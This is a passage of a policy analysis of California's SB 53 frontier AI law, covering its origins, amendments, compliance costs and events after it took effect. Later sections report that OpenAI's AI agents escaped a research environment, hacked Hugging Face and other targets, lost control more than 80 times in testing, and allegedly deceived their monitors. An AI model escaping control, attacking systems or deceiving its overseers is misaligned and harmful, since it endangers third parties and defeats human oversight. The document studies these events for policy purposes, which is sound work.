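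### The evidence dilemma

The group took the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio. The dilemma is that legislators who act early on limited evidence may impose rules that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance in AI could leave society unprepared, perhaps too late to prevent harm.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed easing the dilemma by starting with rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure and incident reports, and using that evidence to decide whether stricter rules are worthwhile. The invented example below shows why the benefits of this approach can outweigh its costs.

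Suppose a strict safety rule would cost developers $100 million a year. It would prevent $500 million in damage a year if frontier models are dangerous and nothing if they are not. Legislators believe there is a 10 percent chance that the models are dangerous.

- If they adopt the strict rule now, its expected benefit is 10% × $500 million = $50 million a year, half of what it costs.
- If they do nothing, they avoid that cost but accept expected damage of $50 million a year.
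- If they spend $5 million on a year of disclosure that settles the question, they can adopt the strict rule only if it is needed. The expected gain in each later year is 10% × ($500 million − $100 million) = $40 million.

Disclosure is by far the best choice in this example, but only because the example assumes that disclosure settles the question within a year. If companies publish vague documents, legislators may learn nothing and face the same choice a year later. If the damage in the first year is a catastrophe, even one year of waiting is too long. The group worried about delay for this reason and warned that the chance to set good rules "may not remain open indefinitely". It compared the situation to the early internet, where security flaws had become very hard to remove.

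### How the group treated costs and benefits

The group's strongest statement about inaction was that the costs of doing nothing now are "extremely high" if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, but it was uncertain whether they are. It did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the damage one would do, or how much any of its recommendations would reduce the risk.

The group did cite figures from other fields. The best known come from the Stern Review, a study for the British government. It estimated that unchecked climate change could cost the equivalent of 5 percent of GDP a year, or up to 20 percent if wider damage is included, while cutting emissions would cost about 1 percent. On those figures, action is worth 5 to 20 times its cost. This ratio can't be applied to AI because it rests on decades of work linking emissions to temperatures and temperatures to economic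 losses, and nobody has a comparable model linking safety rules for AI developers to fewer disasters.

The report is less careful with its figures on internet security. The group wrote that the failure to secure the internet early costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", and in the next sentence put losses to consumers at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP a year. In an economy of about $29 trillion, that is roughly $260 billion to $1.2 trillion. The two figures can't both describe the problem's scale. Even the lower one would be misleading as a measure of the cost of inaction, because better early rules would have prevented only some of the losses.

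The working group recommended incident reporting and cited an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident reporting program would cost billions of dollars to run over ten years. The group thought the benefits would probably be much greater. SB 53 is a far smaller program. California's Department of Justice expected to spend $2 million a year on an earlier version of the bill, which comes to $20 million over ten years, or 1% of $2 billion.

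For the cost to companies, the group relied on an argument rather than data. Economists call a situation Pareto efficient if nobody can improve one thing without making another worse. The group "strongly" believed that the AI industry had not reached that point, so developers could disclose more with little or no loss of security, trade secrets or speed. It gave these reasons:

- Developers already produce much of the information for their own use.
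- Publishing something that competitors already know gives away little.
- Developers can send sensitive facts to the government in confidence.
- Openness about safety may protect a company from some lawsuits, because a court could see that it had followed good practice.

These reasons are plausible, and the first matches the SB 53 sponsors' argument about marginal cost. But the group did not measure what disclosure cost any company. To show that developers disclosed little, it cited an index of 14 major developers, whose scores averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects on society. The low scores show that companies could disclose more, but doing so could still be expensive if the information they keep secret is valuable.

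### What the group recommended

Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". They wanted developers to be more open about where they get training data, how they manage risks, how they protect their models from theft, how they test models before release, and how people use the models afterward. They argued that this information should usually be public, because journalists, researchers and ordinary users are often the first to notice harm, and government has limited staff to look for it.

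**Outside assessment.** Disclosure reveals only what a developer knows, and the group doubted that developers could find every danger themselves. It saw three advantages in outside evaluators: there are thousands of them, they have more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and they do not depend on the company for money. But many developers' terms of service prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing access or being sued. The group favored a "safe harbor", a legal protection for good-faith research like the one security testers have.

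Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report a violation of the law. A developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. The working group suggested that legislators consider covering such cases. It was more cautious about protecting contractors, which would improve accountability but require companies to pay for extra reporting channels and legal work.

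**Incident reporting.** The group proposed requiring developers to report harmful incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It expected this to cost less than other kinds of regulation, since a company has nothing to report until something goes wrong and the government does not have to monitor every company. It advised starting with a short list of serious harms, because earlier systems in other fields had collected so many reports that officials could miss the important ones. Some of the report's writers had also helped write the federal advisory committee recommendation that this proposal draws on, so the two are not independent endorsements.

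A threshold determines who must follow a rule. The group compared four kinds, based on the size of the company, the cost of training or the computing power it uses, the model's performance in safety tests, and the model's effect on society, measured for example by its number of users. Each has a practical weakness. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Safety tests measure danger more directly, but a developer gets the results only after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust.

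The group concluded that computing power should not be the only criterion and would work best as an easy first filter. It thought general measures of company size were usually a bad choice because they could miss small but important developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and catch a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. But it also wrote that a threshold based on revenue or number of employees might suit a law intended to protect startups. Both sides in the debate on SB 53 could therefore cite the report.

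### Criticism from both directions

The group summarized comments on its draft without naming the commenters. Some thought the draft was too suspicious of industry. They wrote that AI companies already published safety reports and invited outsiders to attack their models, which tobacco and oil companies had never done. Others asked for more attention to the costs of transparency, warned against overregulation, or doubted that California's government had the expertise to oversee AI. Several brought up what a statewide incident database would cost the state and the companies reporting to it.

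Other critics said disclosure would not go far enough. Some scholars warn of "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and change nothing. The group agreed that transparency alone does not prevent or repair harm, but replied that public documents would at least let others hold companies to what they had said. Commenters also disagreed about computing thresholds, which some considered necessary and others wanted the group to reject more firmly.

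In the final version, the group added new evidence of danger and said more about models that developers use only internally. But it also warned that forced disclosure could raise free speech problems under the US Constitution, and put more emphasis on keeping the list of reportable incidents short. The Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that a senior adviser at an advocacy group welcomed the final report as a positive step forward. Business groups made most use of the report later, when they quoted it to argue against SB 53.

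### From whistleblowers to a transparency law

SB 53 dates from January 2025. The March 27 version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, had only two parts: protection for whistleblowers at developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model, and the CalCompute consortium. The committee received no timely opposition. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists no votes against the bill in three Senate committee votes or in the 37–0 floor vote on May 28. This record is weak evidence of support for the final law, because senators had not yet seen most of it.

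The July 8 version added safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports, and gave the Attorney General power to update the bill's scope. Wiener and the sponsors presented these as the working group's ideas, and the bill's text supports that claim. Several of its opening statements repeat sentences from the report almost word for word. One changes the meaning by leaving out third-party evaluations, which the group had named alongside whistleblower protections and public information sharing as the main tools for increasing transparency.

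In July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted the same gap in the bill itself. They wrote that SB 53 had not addressed outside audits, a key element of the group's report, and compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to add yearly audits starting in 2030. The delay addressed a concern raised in comments on the group's draft, that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards. The audits would have been fairly narrow, covering whether a developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine that.

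Other July amendments drew only partly on the report. The committee's staff cited it when they asked developers to disclose the capability levels at which they would take extra precautions. The duty to report an imminent danger within 24 hours came from a comparison with New York's RAISE Act, which had a shorter general deadline than SB 53. Staff justified the new revenue threshold of $100 million by citing the group's doubts about relying on computing power alone, and they also wanted to spare startups. But the figure matched one that Anthropic had recently used in its proposal for a transparency law.

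That threshold was the first important departure from the group's advice, though a smaller one than business groups claimed. CalChamber and its allies quoted the group's warning against thresholds based on company size, but not its statement that such thresholds might suit a law meant to protect startups. SB 53 also combined revenue with computing power, so it would not have covered a large retailer that was only experimenting with AI. A small company could still train a dangerous model and escape most of the duties, which the group had also warned about.

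### The September 5 amendments

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in September that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The changes it listed included dropping the audit requirement, raising the revenue threshold, lowering the maximum penalty, and removing the Attorney General's power to change the bill's scope. The committee's staff had negotiated the July version and supported the bill, so they were in a good position to know why it changed.

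The September text raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, but it also gave some light duties to developers below the revenue threshold. Under the July amendments, a developer above the computing threshold had no duties if its revenue was $50 million and all of them if its revenue was $300 million. The September text gives both developers the same light duties, including a short report on each new model and reports of serious incidents. This added some paperwork for the smaller developer and removed much of the larger one's. A developer with $1 billion in revenue kept most of its duties but no longer faced audits. That change saved it no audit fees before 2030, because no audit would have been due until then.

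The cut in the maximum penalty was also less generous than it looks. In July the committee had agreed on penalties that rose with the seriousness of the violation. The September text set a single maximum instead, but the amount still depended on severity.

| Violation by a large developer | Maximum after the July amendments | Maximum from September 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no serious danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
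| Knowing but with no serious danger, or unknowing but dangerous | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, later times | $10 million | $1 million |

The maximum fine fell only for a developer that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. For an innocent mistake, such as publishing a document late, it rose a hundredfold to $1 million, and the developer lost its guaranteed chance to correct a first mistake. A court would be unlikely to impose that much for a late document, but the amendments partly explain why CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association were still complaining in September about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

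The business groups also objected to the Attorney General's power to decide whom the law covered. They agreed that the law should adapt as AI changed, but they did not want an official without technical expertise making that decision. Under the final text, the Department of Technology recommends new definitions each year and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. This lowers the risk that a company will suddenly be covered, but it also makes the law slower to adapt, which was one of the working group's main concerns about thresholds.

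A less noticed amendment shortened the list of incidents that developers must report. The July version of the bill counted the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident in itself. The final text counts it only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign government stole a frontier model, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft until someone was hurt. The final text also dropped the duty to report when a model first reaches a level of ability that the developer has defined as dangerous. These changes broadly fit the group's recommendation of a short list, but the group also valued incident reports as an early warning, and reports made only after an injury give less warning.

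Some changes that business groups wanted were consistent with the report, including the switch from publishing risk assessments of models used internally to sending the state confidential summaries. CalChamber and its allies still objected to the summaries, claiming that the working group had warned against "this level of disclosure". The passage they quoted recommends care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities before the people who can fix them have been notified. It is not an argument against confidential summaries, and the group had written elsewhere that companies could share sensitive commercial information with the government at little risk if the government kept it secure.

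### What SB 53 kept

The table compares the group's recommendations with the final text.

| Recommendation | Clause in SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety and security practices | Large developers publish and follow a framework that covers risk management and protection of unreleased model weights | Kept |
| Publish tests done before release | Large developers summarize their risk assessments and the results | Kept, with less detail than in July |
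| Disclose sources of training data and how people use models | None | Left out; a separate 2024 law covers training data |
| Have outsiders assess risks | Large developers describe how they use outside evaluators | Reduced to disclosure; audits from 2030 dropped |
| Protect outside safety researchers from bans and lawsuits | None | Left out |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Covers employees responsible for safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger | Kept for fewer people; contractors dropped in September |
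| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | Developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public may | Kept, but fewer incidents count |
| Share reports with agencies that can act on them | The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass reports on | Kept as an option |
| Use computing power only as a first filter | Computing power decides who is covered, and revenue decides how heavy the duties are | Partly kept; no test of a model's actual danger |
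| Update thresholds, and replace them if necessary | The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations | Weakened; only the legislature can act |

CalCompute is missing from the table because it did not come from the report. Wiener had included it in SB 1047, and it was in SB 53 months before the group finished its work. Some commenters had asked the group to recommend public funding for AI research, but the group considered the subject outside its scope.

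As the table shows, SB 53 kept most of the recommendations that ask developers to write down and publish what they already do. It dropped or weakened those that would have let other people check, including audits and protections for researchers and contractors. The remaining duties cost less, but the state has less assurance that developers' documents are accurate, and the group's case for low-cost disclosure assumed that someone would verify them. Employees can still report false statements, and the Attorney General can sue over them.

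### Positions on the final bill

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the list of supporters that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published on September 11. In its letter, Anthropic said it preferred federal regulation but argued that AI would advance before Congress reached agreement. It praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Its economic argument was that, without a law, developers in close competition might cut back their safety work and publish less, whereas SB 53 would hold every large developer to the same basic rules. Bores argued much the same for New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic had an interest in this argument because it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models.

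OpenAI and Meta, which had both criticized SB 1047, are not on that list as supporters or opponents. Large companies often leave lobbying to trade groups, so their absence does not show that they were neutral. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill outright. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further, though they acknowledged that recent changes had made "meaningful improvements". The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September 5 amendments.

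The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, and returned it to the Senate for a final vote. When Newsom signed it on September 29, he said it protected communities while letting the AI industry thrive. The working group had given him the study of AI's capabilities that he found missing from SB 1047, and the Department of Technology's yearly review partly met his demand that regulation keep pace with the technology.

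## What has been observed since SB 53 took effect

No frontier developer appears to have published what it spent complying with SB 53 during the law's first eleven months. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the period's best-known AI incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company in July 2026. That November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, using two older laws. There is much less evidence on whether SB 53 has affected where AI companies locate or will cost the state federal money.

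### Publishing frameworks and model reports

The first public dispute over compliance began about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that it was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own system for classifying risks. The framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and those that don't could be fined.

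OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

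OpenAI had already produced the kinds of documents at issue in this dispute before SB 53. It first published a Preparedness Framework in 2023 and had long issued safety reports with major models. This supports the sponsors' claim that the law would add little writing for the leading developers. Anthropic did somewhat more, publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 alongside its existing voluntary policy. Neither example shows how many hours the companies' lawyers and engineers spent, or what the law cost a developer that had published less.

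The dispute shows that under the law, an unclear sentence in a safety policy can create a legal risk rather than just embarrassment. A company can reduce that risk cheaply by promising less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that SB 53 requires companies only to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". A developer that finds a safeguard too expensive can rewrite its framework, publish the new version and explain the change.

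A fine would be small compared with the cost of a delay. Nolan reported that OpenAI could face millions of dollars in penalties, but the maximum is $1 million per violation, so a court would have to find several violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train and stays useful for a year, a one-month delay to add safeguards wastes about $8.3 million, more than eight times the maximum fine for one violation. A developer that cared only about money would release the model and pay the fine. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, though damage to its reputation could cost it more.

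Developers also have to keep their public and confidential statements consistent. In a note on state AI laws, the law firm Cooley (2026) warned that companies could make misrepresentations both in the safety documents they publish and in the confidential summaries and incident reports they send to regulators. A lawyer who checks the public framework must know what the company has told the state in private. This adds work even for a company that already published everything the law requires.

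*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report Ziosi wrote with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, lists several questions California has yet to settle, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. If officials demanded longer frameworks, developers' costs would rise even without a change in the law. The report is a guide for the officials and companies involved, some of whom helped to write it. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which shows that the office has hired at least one AI policy specialist but not how much it spends on SB 53. Another member has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

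### Incidents that developers need not report

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a research environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

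The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

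A break-in at a software company that injures nobody does not fit the first three. The fourth comes closer, because California now alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive the systems that monitor them, but deception alone does not satisfy it.

Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom should have chosen the original bill, SB 1047. That bill would have been more likely to require a report, because it covered incidents in which a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

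A broader definition would have meant more paperwork, but probably not an unreasonable amount. OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident took 40 hours to investigate and write up for the state, at the $395 an hour that Rinehart used for contract software engineers, 80 reports would cost:

80 × 40 × $395 = about $1.26 million.

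The 40 hours is an assumption, and a complicated attack could take far longer to reconstruct. But a company has to investigate a serious loss of control anyway, so only part of this sum would be due to the law. The state would also need enough staff to read the reports. In exchange, officials might have learned about earlier escapes before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

It is unclear how many incident reports the Office of Emergency Services has received, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the office's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that serious events fell outside the definition, or that a developer had broken the law by not reporting an incident.

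### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the state's case roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI knew that its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably.
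2. It deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing them, although it had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control.
3. In the weeks before the attack, it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.
4. Its agents also gained access to other targets, including foreign government databases with health information and critical systems at OpenAI itself.
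5. Its assurances were therefore misleading, and its testing remains a danger to anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

The state must still prove these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singled out his company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the attack.

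The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the public nuisance law, which lets the state act against dangers to the community. It does not cite SB 53, and Bonta's opening summary of the case does not mention it. SB 53 could still support the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another law as an unfair practice. Some of the allegations fit SB 53 well. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about safety, and SB 53 forbids large developers to break their published frameworks or make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

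The older laws can do things that SB 53 cannot.

| | SB 53's safety rules | The laws California cited |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Only the Attorney General | The Attorney General and others, including private plaintiffs who meet certain conditions |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law |
| Other remedies | None | Court orders to change how the company operates and to give up money gained unfairly |
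| What counts | Missing or misleading documents, unreported critical incidents, a broken framework | Any unfair or deceptive business practice, or a danger to the public |

The fine in the right-hand column could be much larger than it looks, because it depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If a judge instead counted one violation for each of a million customers OpenAI had misled, it would be $2.5 billion. A judge would be very unlikely to impose that much, and the state would first have to prove that customers had been misled. Still, the possible penalty is much harder for a company to predict than SB 53's fixed maximum.

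The other remedies could cost OpenAI more than a fine. Bonta wants a court to order changes to its business and make it give up profits from practices he calls risky. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) wrote that the state was seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title instead lists civil penalties and equitable relief, meaning court orders and the return of money. Testing groups have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). An order requiring more people to watch such tests could therefore be expensive, though nobody has estimated the cost.

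The suit also gives a rough idea of what enforcement costs the state. The complaint names eight lawyers besides Bonta. Suppose that each spends half of a year on the case, at the $250,000 per position that the Department of Justice's estimate for SB 53 implies. Then the cost is:

8 × ½ × $250,000 = $1 million.

That is half of the $2 million a year the department expected to spend on all its work under the July 2025 version of SB 53. The real figure could be higher, because lawyers cost more than the mix of staff in that estimate and the state may need technical experts. One disputed case against a rich company could easily use up most of the budget.

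The California Department of Justice opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and, around the end of September, issued an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, California Department of Justice, 2026). Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, the state is paying lawyers to obtain facts that a broader reporting rule would have required OpenAI to send it.

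None of this spending is strictly a cost of SB 53, and OpenAI's legal exposure in this case does not depend on SB 53, because California could have sued under the older laws if the bill had never passed. Bonta treats the missing safeguards as a cost to the public. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), his office argued that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. The fiscal analyses left out this kind of cost, and the state has not estimated it.

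Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorized access to an Australian health database. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want to halt further development. A court order to do so would cost the companies far more than complying with SB 53, but it would be difficult to win. The case is further evidence that the largest legal risks AI companies face in California come from laws other than SB 53.

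### Calls for a stricter law

In August 2026, a month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a reversal by a company that had opposed the law, but the Assembly committee's September 2025 list of opponents did not include OpenAI.

The request suggests that OpenAI did not find SB 53's existing duties ruinous, because a company struggling with a law would be unlikely to ask for more of it. But OpenAI had other reasons to ask, since it needed to repair its reputation and stricter rules would also bind its competitors. With its resources, OpenAI can afford new requirements more easily than a smaller developer can, so its support is poor evidence of what those requirements would cost the rest of the industry.

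Newsom also issued an executive order on September 18 telling state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory outside verification, auditors working inside companies, shutdown mechanisms and broader incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). SB 1047 had included yearly audits and a shutdown requirement.

California also has two newer laws on AI audits, but neither requires a developer to buy one. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of auditors with state credentials, and the criteria for choosing them are due in May 2027. A developer sued over harm from AI can cite an audit by one of these auditors in its defense, but the audit does not settle whether the developer is liable. AB 1405 sets up a register that AI auditors must join from 2029.

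Spending in 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to later years. SB 53 does not currently require audits, so developers would have to pay new fees if legislators made audits compulsory. New California bills normally take effect the following January, so legislators would need a two-thirds vote or another special route to impose such rules much sooner.

### Investment, jobs and tax revenue

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted in 2024 that companies and engineers would leave California. Events since January 2026 cannot confirm or refute those predictions, because SB 1047 never took effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the later law a "pared-down successor". SB 53 lacks the release ban that worried developers most, so companies that would have left under SB 1047 might stay under SB 53.

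Even for SB 53, the evidence is limited. The Governor's Office counted 32 California companies among the 50 on the *Forbes* list of leading private AI businesses in 2025, and 33 in 2026. These counts give no sign of an exodus, but they differ by only one company. The list also doesn't show where the companies hired new staff or where founders decided not to start a business. It is also unclear whether any company has moved because of SB 53.

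Even good data on investment, hiring and new firms would be hard to interpret less than a year after SB 53 took effect. Companies sign office leases for several years, and some decisions made in 2026 will only show up in later figures. The AI boom and a few very large funding rounds could also hide any effect of the law.

Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing hiring at developers just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold with hiring at AI companies just below it. Both groups face the same rents, taxes and demand for AI, but only the larger developers have the heavier duties. If the larger developers began to place a smaller share of their new jobs in California while the smaller ones did not, SB 53 would be a plausible cause. But very few companies train frontier models, so one company's plans for a new office could determine the result.

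State tax revenue is an even less sensitive measure. If 1 percent of the research workers in Encina's study left, California would lose about $18.6 million a year in income tax, roughly 0.15 percent of the $12.8 billion fall in capital gains revenue that officials expected between 2021 and 2023. When share prices rise, employees of AI companies owe more tax on their shares, which could hide the departure of hundreds of workers. Neither a rise in revenue during the AI boom nor a fall after a market crash would therefore show whether SB 53 did damage.

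A proposed tax also makes it hard to tell why individual people left California. In late 2025, a health care workers' union proposed a ballot measure for a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of billionaires who were living in the state on January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. A founder with $2 billion would have owed about $100 million. SB 53's fines are at most $1 million per violation, and the company pays them. If a billionaire left shortly before January 1, the tax is a far more likely reason than SB 53.

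Developers can also face expensive lawsuits in states without a frontier AI law. When California filed its case against OpenAI, at least eight other states were already suing the company, mostly over harm they attribute to its chatbot, according to Boone. Florida, whose leaders often present it as friendlier to business than California, had sued in June.

### The federal response and money for California

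Federal retaliation is a possible cost that nobody included in the estimates for SB 53. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. It has three parts that matter here:

- The US Department of Justice was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court.
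- The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the right to free speech.
- States with such laws were to lose access to some remaining money from a federal broadband program, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

The order did not name SB 53 or state how much money California could lose. SB 53 is an obvious candidate for the second part because it consists largely of disclosure rules. Moses writes that the task force targets California's laws, among others, but suing over a law is different from withholding grants. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department has formally listed SB 53 as onerous or California has lost any money because of it.

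The federal government allotted California about $1.86 billion from the broadband program in 2023, mainly to build internet connections in places without good service. The order applies only to money left over after states have paid for those connections, so the amount at risk is smaller, perhaps much smaller. Conditions on other grants could put more money at risk, but states could challenge those conditions in court, arguing that Congress had not authorized them.

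Even a small chance of losing federal money could exceed what the state spends on running the law. For example, a 5 percent chance of losing $200 million in grants because of SB 53 would be an expected loss of $10 million, or five years of spending at the $2 million a year that the state's Department of Justice had estimated. The 5 percent and the $200 million are invented for illustration. Other California AI laws might also lead to the same penalty, in which case repealing SB 53 alone would not recover the money.

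Congress could replace state AI rules with a national law. Barmann reported that a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress in November 2026. If a federal law overrode SB 53 but imposed similar duties, developers would save little beyond the work of dealing with several states, while California would no longer have to pay for its own reporting system.
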